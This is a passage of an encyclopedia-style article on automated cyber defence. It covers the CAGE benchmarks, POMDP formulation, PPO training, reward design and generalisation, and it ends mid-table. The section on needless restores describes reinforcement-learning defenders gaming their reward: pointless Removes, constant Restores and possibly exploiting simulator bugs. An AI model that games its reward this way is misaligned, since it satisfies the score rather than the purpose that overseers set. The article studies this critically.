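# Reinforcement learning, game theory and generative models in automated cyber defence

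## Automated cyber defence as a decision problem

Automated cyber defence uses software to choose and carry out responses to an ongoing intrusion on a computer network. The software reads alerts from the network and decides whether to look more closely at a machine, kill a process on it, wipe and reinstall it, cut it off from its neighbours, or leave it alone. Intrusion detection, a larger field, produces alerts but leaves the response to a person. In a 2023 joint report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute in London reviewed the literature and found five times as many applications of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) to detection as to response.

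The case for automating the response as well is that intrusions move quickly. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe intrusions that spread from host to host in minutes, while security staff see them only through alerts that are mostly noise. Every response has a drawback, whether or not the machine was compromised. A defender that reacts to each alert keeps taking working machines away from their users, and one that waits for proof may get it only when the attacker reaches the most important server.

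Researchers take their names for the parties from security exercises. The defender is the blue agent, and the attacker, whether a program or a person, is the red agent. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025) describes red teaming as a military and industrial practice for finding exploitable gaps, in which a blue team defends the network against a mock attack. Simulators add green agents, which are programs that imitate ordinary staff, whose work the defender should not disrupt. In the CAGE Challenge competition that supplies the newest common benchmark, built-in rules control the red and green agents, and entrants train only the blue ones, according to its *Getting Started* guide.

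The field is young. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a Cyber Grand Challenge in which computers attacked and defended one another without human help. CSET found almost no machine learning in the entries. Practical work began to grow quickly in 2021, when Australia's Defence Science and Technology (DST) Group published CybORG, a simulator for training attackers and defenders. The first CAGE challenge (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), which used CybORG, opened that August. The challenges are organised by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. DST Group's *Call for Submissions* for the second round referred to defence "at machine speed and scale". According to TTCP's *cage challenge* page, CAGE 2 ran from April to July 2022 and CAGE 3 ran the following winter. A Cardiff University team won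 CAGE 2. CAGE 4 followed in February 2024.

### From a foothold to the critical server

CAGE 2 simulates an intrusion into a network that serves a factory. The network has three subnets with firewalls between them: staff computers, enterprise servers that support the staff, and operational machines, including the server that keeps the factory running. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) starts the scenario after the break-in, when the attacker already has root access, meaning full administrative control, on one staff computer. The attacker's goal is to stop the operational server.

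The attacker takes over each further machine in several steps. It finds the hosts on a subnet, then probes one to learn what services it runs. It exploits a weakness in one of those services, which usually gives it only an ordinary user's rights, and then escalates those rights to root. The Alan Turing Institute's developer guide to the game, available on Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page, gives the route of the most direct attacker. This attacker moves from staff computer 1 or 2 to enterprise server 1, or from computer 3 or 4 to enterprise server 0, and from either server to enterprise server 2. From there it can reach the operational server, take it over and run Impact, the action that disrupts the server's service.

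The defender never sees this chain directly, but after each step it receives a short status for every host. The status can show no activity, a scan, an exploit detected on the last turn, an exploit detected earlier, or a past attempt to clean the machine, though not whether the cleaning worked. Scans are always detected, and most exploits are detected 95% of the time. These conditions are easier than those on a working network, which also produces alerts when nothing is wrong.

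The table lists the defender's main actions and their durations under TTCP's CAGE 4 rules. In CAGE 2, every action takes one step, and the defender has no action for blocking traffic.

| Action | Effect | Steps in CAGE 4 | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects flagged activity across the network; the default action | 1 | None |
| Analyse | Examines one host for malware | 2 | None directly, but it occupies the defender |
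| Deploy decoy | Starts a fake service that staff never use, so any contact with it points to an attacker | 2 | None directly |
| Remove | Stops malicious processes on a host | 3 | None directly |
| Restore | Returns a host to a known good state | 5 | The host is unavailable in the meantime |
| Block traffic | Isolates one network zone from another | 1 | Staff who need the connection cannot work |

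Much of the difficulty lies in choosing between Remove and Restore. Kiely and colleagues explain that in CAGE 2, Remove works only while the attacker has an ordinary user's rights, and once it has root, only Restore gets it out. Both sides move at the same time. According to the guide on Ecosyste.ms, an escalation beats a Remove on the same step but loses to a Restore. An attacker that exploits a host and escalates on the next step therefore has root before a Remove prompted by the exploit alert can take effect. The defender must either accept the penalty for a Restore or have placed a decoy beforehand.

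### Playbooks, policies and the person in the loop

Organisations already automate part of this work. A playbook is a fixed, hand-written response that runs when a given alert fires. For example, it might isolate a laptop when the signature of known malware turns up on it. Rice and colleagues report that playbooks in production isolate or reinstall machines without human involvement, though they know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that does so.

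"Without a person in the loop" means that nobody approves each action beforehand. People still write the playbook, decide which alerts trigger it and are responsible for the result. The fully autonomous defender that CSET envisages would make even high-stakes decisions without prior approval, but only within authorised bounds. People would still design, test and audit it, and its operators would need to be able to redirect it or shut it down. Most of the experts CSET consulted regarded partial autonomy as a necessary stage on the way to full autonomy.

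The right degree of autonomy can differ from one action to the next. CSET proposes a scale, like the one for self-driving cars, based on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. A needless decoy does little harm, so an agent might place decoys freely but need approval before wiping someone's computer. An agent that waits for approval at every step loses its advantage in speed. People are sometimes fast enough, though, because large files take time to copy out of a network and some attackers move slowly to avoid detection.

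A playbook ties one alert to one response. An alert on a spare laptop and the same alert on a server in the middle of a critical job lead to the same action, unless the playbook's author accounted for the difference. In the research literature, a policy is any rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, so a playbook is a simple policy written by hand. A program can instead learn or compute a policy that takes into account the whole history of observations and what each action makes possible later. Vyas and colleagues make a related distinction between single-step response, which considers only the immediate outcome, and sequential response, where the benefit of an action may come several moves later.

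### The formal model

The standard mathematical model for a sequence of decisions under such uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, worked through the source code of CAGE 2 and put the game in this form, which supplies an example for each part:

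- S is the set of states, where a state is everything relevant that is true of the network at one moment. For Hammar and colleagues each host is unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised or under root control. The state also covers the decoys, the services still running, the number of clients, and the attacker's strategy and latest action.
- A is the set of actions: analyse a host, start a decoy on it, remove malware from it, restore it, or do nothing.
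- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, the chance that the network moves from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action a. The attacker's own moves are part of this.
- R is the reward, a number after each step. In CAGE 2 it combines the price of the defender's action with the cost of disrupted services and of the attacker's presence.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation in each state. The defender of CAGE 2 sees a noisy activity signal from every host in place of the host's true condition.
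- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The defender's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step t onwards is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards of the steps that follow. Since the attacker sits inside P, the model treats it as part of the surroundings, like the weather. That is accurate for an attacker that follows fixed rules. It is much less so for one that studies the defender and changes its approach.

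"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the network got there. Observations lack this property. A quiet host may be clean, or may be one where the detector missed an exploit ten steps ago, and only the earlier observations can help to tell these apart. The defender therefore needs a memory, and the exact way to keep one is a belief: a probability for every possible state, given everything seen and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

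b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum updates the old belief to account for whatever may have happened during the step, including a move by the attacker. The factor O(o | s′) then gives more weight to states in which this observation was likely, and η rescales the results to add up to 1.

Updating the belief exactly soon becomes impractical. Thirteen hosts with five possible conditions each give about 1.2 billion states, not counting decoys or clients, and the computation for each update grows with the square of the number of states. Practical defenders approximate the belief or use a neural network that maps observations to actions without computing a belief.

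### One host, two alerts

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a host has a 1% chance of being compromised before any alert, and that an alert fires on 90% of compromised hosts and 3.3% of clean ones. Among 10,000 such hosts, 100 are compromised and 90 of those raise an alert, as do about 327 of the 9,900 clean hosts. Only 90 of the 417 alerts, or about 22%, therefore indicate a real compromise. Most alerts are false even though the detector is good, because clean hosts far outnumber compromised ones.

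Now a second alert arrives on the same host, from an independent detector with the same error rates. The calculation starts this time from 22%:

(0.216 × 0.9) ÷ (0.216 × 0.9 + 0.784 × 0.033) ≈ 0.88

The belief rises to 88%. If the second detector had stayed silent, it would have dropped to about 3%. Both figures assume the detectors are independent. If one harmless backup job set off both, the second alert adds no information, and the belief should stay near 22%.

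Suppose further that restoring the host carries a loss of 1 and leaving it compromised a loss of 3. The expected loss from waiting is then three times the defender's belief that the host is compromised, so the defender should restore when that belief exceeds one third. After one alert the expected loss from waiting is about 0.65, so the defender waits. After two alerts it is about 2.65, so the defender restores. A playbook that restored on every first alert would restore 417 of the 10,000 hosts, 327 of which were not compromised. Its author could write the better policy by hand by requiring two alerts, but this gets harder as the number of hosts, alerts and actions grows.

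If the defender also has an Analyse action that reveals the true state with certainty, the same calculation gives the value of that information. After one alert, analysing first and restoring only if necessary has an expected loss of 0.22, plus any loss from the analysis itself, compared with 0.65 for waiting. The analysis is therefore worth up to 0.43. After two alerts, it is worth only about 0.12, because the result would rarely change the decision.

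The example leaves out what happens next. While the defender waits, the attacker may move on to another host, so the loss from a missed compromise is not fixed at 3. It depends on which other hosts the attacker can reach from that host, what the attacker does with it and how well the defender acts from then on. Most of the effort in learning or computing a policy goes into estimating that future loss.

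### The simulators and the two main benchmarks

A defender cannot work those costs out by passively watching a network. Hammar and colleagues proved that an optimal policy exists for their model of CAGE 2, but also that a defender cannot identify the effects of its actions from observations alone, because two networks can produce identical observations and still respond differently to the same intervention. The defender needs either the model itself or somewhere to experiment, and an organisation can hardly use its production network for trial and error.

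Several simulators fill the gap. CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released as open source in 2021, is mainly used to train attackers. Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reduces a network to an abstract graph whose nodes an attacker compromises and a defender restores. Cyberwheel combines a simulator with an emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines. Hicks and colleagues praise it for building the defender's observations from existing detection tools. But the two scenarios that recur in published comparisons both run on CybORG.

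#### CAGE 2

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), one defender protects 13 hosts: five staff computers, three enterprise servers, four operational hosts and the defender's own machine. Each observation has 52 bits, four for each host. The defender chooses from 145 actions. Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, need no target. The other 143 apply Analyse, Remove, Restore or one of eight kinds of decoy to a particular host.

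The defender faces attackers that follow set rules. B-line knows the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander does not know the layout, and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before moving to the next subnet. A third program, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender acts when there is no threat. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the opening moves of B-line and Meander and found them easy to tell apart, because scans of two different hosts within the first four steps identify the attacker as Meander.

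Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − x − 10m

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has root. The −1 excludes the starting foothold, which the defender cannot remove. The term x is 1 if the defender ran a Restore, and m is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. If an attacker has followed the direct route, with root on one extra staff computer, two enterprise servers and the operational server, and has just run Impact, the defender loses 13.1 points on that step. The disruption penalty continues until the defender restores the server, so the defender would lose 131 points over ten such steps, compared with one point for a timely Restore. Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps, the score is the sum of the rewards, and the best possible score is zero.

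The reward does not model staff. It represents all disruption by deducting one point per Restore, regardless of which machine goes down or who was using it. The original code also has faults that affect play. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found exploits that did not reliably trigger the penalty, hosts where detection worked far less often than it should, and a decoy that the program treated as a different one. They released a corrected version together with MiniCAGE, a reimplementation that runs up to about a thousand times faster when it simulates many networks in parallel. Results reported for CAGE 2 can therefore come from different programs.

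#### CAGE 4

CAGE 4 divides the defence among five agents. The setting is a fictional military base that operates drones, with two deployed networks, a headquarters and a contractor's network. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one defender per zone. A fifth defender covers the three zones of the headquarters. The contractor's network has no defender, and the attacker starts there and always keeps a foothold. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user hosts, and these numbers change from episode to episode. Some defenders can exchange messages, but only eight bits at a time.

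Simulated users work on every host. Under the published penalties, the team loses points when a user cannot work locally or reach a service, and when the attacker runs Impact. Each user action has a 1% chance of setting off a false alert, so a hundred busy users produce about one false alert per step. Occasionally a user also opens a phishing email and lets in a new attacker. The attacker can scan aggressively, which takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert, or stealthily, which takes three steps and has a 25% chance.

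An episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three mission phases, which change what each zone is worth. In the first phase, the penalty is one point each time a user in Operational Zone A fails to do local work. In the second phase, when that zone's mission is active, the penalty is ten points. A Restore there keeps the machine out of use for five steps. If its user tries to work on every one of those steps, the penalties total five points in the first phase and fifty in the second, so the right response to the same alert depends on the mission phase. The simulator also deducts one point for each Restore, a penalty that Rice and colleagues point out is missing from the published reward tables.

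Actions that last several steps add another complication, because a defender running a Restore cannot respond to anything else until it finishes, and TTCP's rules do not allow it to cancel. With five defenders working at different speeds, a new alert may reach the only agent responsible for that zone while it is busy.

The attacker is a script named FiniteStateRedAgent. It tracks its progress on each host and draws its next action from a table of probabilities that stays fixed throughout the episode, whatever the defenders do. On a host it has scanned in a subnet it has yet to map, it attempts an exploit half the time and otherwise either continues mapping or checks for decoys. With an ordinary user's rights on such a host, it is equally likely to escalate its privileges or continue mapping. With root access there, it continues mapping half the time and is otherwise equally likely to stop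 services or degrade them.

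## Reinforcement learning with a single defending agent

A defender that learns by reinforcement starts with a nearly random policy and improves it against a simulated attacker. In each training cycle, the program plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and records every observation, action and reward. It then estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better ones slightly more likely and the worse ones slightly less likely. The program needs no model of the network or the attacker, but it needs a great many observations and rewards. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, retrained the program that won CAGE 2 in runs of 75,000 episodes and found no significant improvement after the first 50,000.

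### How PPO adjusts a policy

Most CAGE 2 entries learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V(o), the current policy's expected return after observation o. If the critic estimated a loss of 8 points over the rest of an episode and the defender lost only 5, the action it had just taken gets an advantage of +3.

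The obvious next step is to raise the probability of actions with positive advantages. But one batch of episodes is a noisy sample, and repeated adjustments to the same sample can change the policy so much that it gets worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by limiting how much the program can gain from any one change. PPO maximises

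L = Ê[ min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

- t numbers the steps in the batch, and Ê is the average over all of them.
- ρₜ is the probability that the adjusted policy gives to the action taken at step t, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. It starts at 1.
- Âₜ is the estimated advantage of that action, which is the discounted return that followed it minus V(oₜ). If the batch stops in mid-episode, the critic's estimate stands in for the missing part of the return.
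- ε sets how far a probability can usefully move on one batch. A typical value is 0.2.
- clip replaces ρₜ with the nearer limit when it lies outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose the policy restored a server 10% of the time after a particular set of alerts, and restoring had a positive advantage. L rises until the probability of restoring reaches 12% and is flat from there, so this batch provides no incentive to raise it further. If the advantage is negative, L stops improving once the probability falls below 8%. The min matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If restoring has a negative advantage but its probability has risen to 15%, the unclipped product is the smaller one, so maximising L still pushes the probability back down.

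Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. The full objective usually also includes a term that trains the critic and a small bonus that encourages the policy to keep trying different actions.

Q-learning, the main alternative, estimates Q(o, a), the return expected from taking action a after observation o and acting as well as possible afterwards. It picks the action with the highest estimate, so it needs no separate policy network. After each step it moves Q(o, a) towards r + γ max Q(o′, a′), where o′ is the next observation and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Q-learning can reuse old experience, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few passes. However, each estimate depends on other estimates, so errors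 can spread and make training unstable. According to the 2023 paper by Bates and colleagues, the work behind the winning CAGE 2 entry began with a Q-network and switched to PPO because of concerns about stability.

The choice between Q-learning and PPO may matter less than this history suggests. In *Beyond Rewards*, Bates and colleagues trained defenders with both. Q-learning left fewer machines compromised than PPO under all five reward schemes tested in the abstract simulator Yawning Titan. In MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2, PPO was slightly ahead under three of four reward schemes. Hicks and colleagues argue that the algorithm is less of a bottleneck than the problem of how to express network defence as a learning task.

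### Input and output in CAGE 2

In CAGE 2 the actor takes the 52-bit observation as input. For each host, two bits indicate whether the attacker has scanned or exploited it, and two indicate the attacker's level of access: none, user or administrator. The actor outputs one number for each of the 145 actions, and the program turns these numbers into probabilities before drawing an action. The critic takes the same 52 bits and returns a single number. These networks are small by current standards. The actor in *Beyond Rewards* has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 17,000 adjustable weights.

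Small networks decide quickly. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) timed the entries that their team at Apple submitted to the competition. A single PPO network took 0.27 milliseconds per decision, and a combination of 37 networks took 28 milliseconds.

### The CAGE 2 competition

Each entry played against B-line, Meander and the inactive Sleep attacker for 30, 50 and 100 steps, and its total was the sum of the nine average scores. Wolk and colleagues report that, among the organisers' baselines, a defender that never acted scored −3,112, one that acted at random scored −2,016, and one that followed a rule using only Restore scored −824. A plain PPO defender scored −95. The rule reacted only to the latest observation, much as a simple playbook does, so the comparison shows the benefit of learning over a crude playbook but not how a carefully written one would have done.

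Kiely and colleagues sorted the entries into four classes:

- Single-agent entries used one network against every attacker.
- Hierarchical entries trained several networks, typically one per attacker, and a selector that chose among them.
- Ensembles passed each observation to many networks and took the action with the most votes.
- The only entry without a neural network searched ahead through possible moves. It scored lowest, and was so slow that the organisers ran only two episodes in each setting.

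The table gives the highest- and lowest-placed entries in each of the three learned classes, with average scores for 100-step episodes. Each score is the midpoint of the 95% confidence interval reported by Kiely and colleagues.

| Class | Entry (place) | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | PPO specialists plus hand-written rules (1st) | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Hierarchical | PPO that chose an action, then a target (14th) | −17.4 | −57.7 |
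| Ensemble | Vote among five groups of PPO networks (2nd) | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| Ensemble | Vote among Q-networks (17th) | −24.0 | −67.9 |
| Single network | PPO retrained in one setting after another (8th) | −19.6 | −18.7 |
| Single network | PPO with an exploration bonus (16th) | −54.0 | −28.7 |

Kiely and colleagues concluded that the hierarchical approach was the most capable. But the differences within each class are larger than the differences between the best entries of each, and the "hierarchical" label covers different designs. The 14th-placed entry, for example, had no specialists for particular attackers. Specialists also suited this contest unusually well, because there were only two active attackers and their first few moves identify them. All the learned defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though that attacker was less efficient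 than the ones the defenders had trained against.

Some of the winner's advantage came from hand-written rules. Plain PPO would place the same decoy twice or pick a type that worked poorly on that host. The Cardiff team let the network decide only where to put a decoy, and a fixed ranking supplied the most effective type still available. Merging the eight decoy types into one action per host would alone cut the number of actions from 145 to 54. A related technique, action masking, removes actions that cannot work in the current situation. Hicks and colleagues recommend it because a program otherwise wastes training time learning that invalid actions achieve nothing.

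The Cardiff entry won with a total of −54.57, and the next four scored between −57 and −57.5. Wolk and colleagues also trained a defender with perfect alerts, and assumed that it knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, about the same as the winner. They used mostly default settings for it, so its score is not an upper limit, but imperfect detection evidently did not lower the top entries' scores much.

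The small gaps at the top depended on the version of the simulator. In August 2022, after the deadline, the organisers fixed a fault in the defender's first observation and an exploit that had failed on two staff computers. When Bates and colleagues retrained the winning program on the repaired version, the sum of its average scores fell to about −59.3, a drop larger than its lead over the second-placed entry. Nobody retrained the other entries, so the ranking might have stayed the same.

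### What two of the entries actually did

The leading entries reached similar scores by different means. Kiely and colleagues counted each entry's actions and found that the second and third relied heavily on decoys, while the winner mostly analysed hosts and removed malware. They inferred that the winner was removing the attacker before it could gain root access. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, checked what those actions achieved. They modified the evaluation program to record the true state of every host before each defensive move, and ran 9,000 episodes each for the Cardiff entry and the third-placed Mindrake.

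The Remove actions had almost no effect. Remove works only on a host where the attacker has user-level access. About 56% of the Cardiff defender's moves were Removes, but only 0.26% of its moves were Removes on such a host. This defender used Remove when it had no successful exploit to respond to. In the same situation, Mindrake usually placed another decoy. When the attacker broke into an enterprise server, both defenders usually restored it at once, and they generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps.

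Claypoole and colleagues found that the decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker root access directly, but this often led to more exploits that gave only user-level access. The decoys look more effective against scripted attackers than they would against a person, because these attackers do not learn from a failed exploit and tend to repeat it. According to Emerson and colleagues, faults in the simulator probably influenced the strategies too.

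Claypoole and colleagues were more critical of the restores. Between 65% and 70% were used on hosts where the attacker had only user-level access, and where they thought a Remove, which carries no penalty, would have worked just as well. This depends on the order of events within a step. They describe the defender as moving first, but according to the game's developer guide, an escalation takes precedence over a Remove on the same step. If the guide is right, a Remove would often have come too late, and some of the restores they count as wasteful were sensible.

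### How a reward produces needless restores

Both habits are related to how the reward penalises actions. CAGE 2 has no penalty for Remove, so a defender that spends half its time removing malware that is not there loses no points. On a real network, killing processes every few minutes would soon annoy users.

This is a mild case of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The paper distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and the behaviour follows the scoring rules but is contrary to their purpose. In the other, the program exploits a bug or an omission in the simulated world. CAGE may also have had cases of the second kind. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar states helped a defender in CAGE 1 but did not help the winning CAGE 2 program on the repaired simulator. The 2023 paper by Bates and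 colleagues suggests that the earlier gain may have come partly from strategies that relied on bugs.

The reward in CAGE 2 is dense, meaning that it combines many separate penalties and gives feedback on most steps. A sparse reward responds to only a few outcomes. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but the sizes of the penalties determine how the agent weighs different kinds of harm against each other. In CAGE 2, the one-point penalty for a Restore equals the penalty for leaving a server under the attacker's control for one step, or an ordinary host for ten. If a defender must either restore a server now or leave it alone for the last 20 steps, waiting has an expected loss of 20 times the probability that the server is compromised, so a probability above 5% justifies a Restore. For a staff computer the threshold is 50%, and with fewer than ten steps left a Restore is not justified even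 if the computer is certainly compromised. The defender often scores best by letting the attacker keep the staff computers and restoring the servers each time it returns.

In *Beyond Rewards*, Bates and colleagues observed this pattern. Their defenders trained on the standard reward in MiniCAGE restored a machine on 85.6 of every 100 steps, 57 of them on enterprise hosts and only 16 on staff computers. But these defenders were bad at maximising the reward. They lost about 99 points per episode, while the retrained competition winner lost 16 against the same attacker on the earlier code. Each restore costs a point, so the winner cannot have averaged more than 16 restores per episode. A much better policy is therefore possible under the standard reward. The penalties made it easy for defenders to learn constant restoring, and training with ordinary settings did not lead them to a better policy.

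Rescaling every penalty by the same factor does not change the ranking of policies, but it can affect what a defender learns. In the 2023 experiments, dividing the penalties by ten left the retrained winner's score against B-line unchanged, but its score against Meander over 100 steps fell from −17.0 to −43.7, measured on the original scale. Multiplying the penalties by ten did no significant harm, so the small penalties probably gave too weak a signal to learn from. People usually choose the size of penalties by judgement, though in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) a language model proposes them.

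### Testing simpler rewards

*Beyond Rewards* tests whether a defender does better with a reward based only on the goal. Bates and colleagues compared five reward schemes. The sparse positive reward gives +1 on each step when the attacker holds no nodes or, in MiniCAGE, none beyond the staff subnet. The sparse negative reward gives −1 only when the attacker holds every node or disrupts the operational server. A third scheme combines the two. The dense negative reward deducts a point per compromised node, and the complex dense reward adds penalties for the defender's actions. In MiniCAGE, the complex dense reward is the standard CAGE 2 formula.

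They could not compare the schemes by reward, since each has its own scale. Instead, they counted compromised nodes during each step and at its end, and took the higher count, because the usual score misses machines that the attacker takes and the defender recovers within the same step. They measured risk as the average over the worst 5% of results. Each scheme had 25 independent training runs, and each trained defender then played 1,000 episodes. The Yawning Titan networks were chains of 2 to 50 nodes, with an attacker that attacked on 90% of steps and always succeeded. In MiniCAGE the attacker was B-line.

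| Reward | Yawning Titan: nodes compromised | MiniCAGE: nodes compromised | MiniCAGE: worst 5% | Server disruptions per episode | Restores per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66.3 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75.2 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 28.6 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | – | – | – | – |
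| Complex dense | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 85.6 |

The last three columns are also for MiniCAGE. In Yawning Titan, the two schemes that reward a clean network clearly did best. In the 50-node network, with the attacker moving first in each step, all 25 runs under each of them found the best possible policy, and none did under either dense reward. The sparse negative reward failed because, as the defender improved, it lost the whole network so rarely that it had almost no signal left to learn from. Adding a constant to the sparse positive reward, so that it gave 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, made little difference, so its success did not come from being positive.

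The order of moves strongly affected the results. When the attacker always moved first, defenders under the two successful schemes, the sparse positive reward and the combined reward, allowed an average of 0.9 compromised nodes. When the order was random, the averages rose to 6.9 for the sparse positive reward, 4.5 for the combined reward, and between 11 and 14 for the dense rewards. Bates and colleagues recommend testing with random order because real attackers do not take turns with defenders.

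The case for the sparse positive reward is much weaker in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two environments. Its results were only slightly better on average, and its worst results were worse. The attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as under the standard reward, though only about once in four episodes. But it gained root on enterprise hosts far less, with an average count of 1.3 per episode compared with 21.8. Bates and colleagues consider this the better outcome because the attacker mostly stays on staff computers, and they suspect that more tuning would reduce the disruptions. A factory whose priority is its operational server could reasonably prefer the standard reward.

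They also report that sparse rewards led to more sparing use of Restore, even without a penalty for using it. In MiniCAGE this was sparing only by comparison, since 66 restores in 100 steps would make a network very hard to work on. In Yawning Titan, with the attacker moving first, the defenders with the "best possible" policy restored a node on every step. The measure does not reflect this fault because it counts compromised nodes but not disruption to users.

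Hicks and colleagues likewise recommend sparse rewards tied to the goal, but Hicks and Bates co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. Their workshop's advice on evaluation is easier to accept, because a high average reward shows only that a defender has optimised that reward. Testers should also record which hosts the attacker reached and what the defender did there. Sparse rewards also have a practical limit. They work in these simulators partly because every episode starts from a clean or nearly clean network, where the defender immediately encounters the state it should preserve.

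### Changing priorities after training

An organisation's priorities can change during an incident, when there is no time to choose a new reward and train again. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, leave the trained network as it is and alter the probabilities that it produces:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

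Here π_RL is the trained PPO policy. The second policy, π_align, involves no further reinforcement learning. It scores each action by its immediate benefit to the servers that matter for a chosen priority, and gives higher-scoring actions higher probabilities. The priorities are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. In the adaptive version, α is 1 whenever the defender observes an attack affecting one of the relevant servers, and 0 otherwise.

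The test used an enlarged CAGE 2 network with authentication, database and front-end servers. The reward did not depend on these servers, so the PPO defender did not learn to protect them. For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues also retrained defenders with a bonus for protective actions. The table shows two of their settings, both against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for these servers. Damage is a weighted measure of the attacker's success against the servers, and lower is better.

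| Method | 16 hosts, confidentiality: score | Damage | 46 hosts, availability: score | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| Fixed mixture, α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 | −11,627 | 0.14 |
| Priority policy only, α = 1 | −3,648 | 0.27 | −29,726 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 | −11,206 | 0.08 |
| Retrained with the larger bonus | −723 | 0.27 | −2,974 | 0.48 |

On the small network, adaptive shaping halved the damage without new training, but retraining halved it with less harm to the original score. On the 46-host network, retraining for availability largely failed, while adaptive shaping still protected the servers. It did so by neglecting everything else, and its score was more than five times as bad as that of PPO alone. When the priority on this network was confidentiality, the retrained defender allowed about as much damage as the adaptive one (0.32 and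 0.31), with a similar score. Mujtaba and colleagues' claim that retraining collapses at scale therefore does not hold for every priority.

They also report an alignment score, the share of steps on which the defender chose an action that served the priority. On the small network, the adaptive version scored about 0.52 and the fixed half-and-half mixture about 0.51, so the switching rule added very little by that measure. The adaptive version did better against attackers that went straight for the servers tied to a single priority. When the targets were the database and authentication servers, it reduced the damage to 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the fixed mixture, and also lost fewer points. Its main weakness is that it switches only after an attack has affected an important server, and Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that a rule responding to earlier signs of compromise would do better.

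## Reinforcement learning for large and changing networks

A typical PPO defender for CAGE 2 works on only one computer network. If an administrator adds a host, the input grows from 52 to 56 bits, and the output grows from 145 to 156 actions because each host has eleven actions of its own. An actor with 64 units per hidden layer then needs 256 extra weights on the input side and 715 on the output side, all untrained. The old policy cannot run on the changed network, so its owner has to train a new policy.

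A designer can instead use padding, which reserves empty slots for hosts that may join later. CAGE 4 gives each subnet room for 16 hosts and treats actions aimed at an empty slot as invalid (Dudman and Bull, 2025, *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*). But an ordinary neural network learns a separate meaning for each position in its input. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) doubt in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that padding helps much, because the same position can hold one kind of machine in training and another in use.

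Wolk and colleagues had already measured how much this matters. They ran their six CAGE 2 entries, without retraining, on three altered versions of the network. The number of hosts and the two attack scripts stayed the same. In one version four staff computers swapped positions, in another two enterprise servers did, and the third had extra routes from the staff computers to the servers. The table shows total scores for four of the six entries.

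| Defender (CAGE 2 place) | Original network | Staff computers swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among five groups of PPO networks (2nd) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
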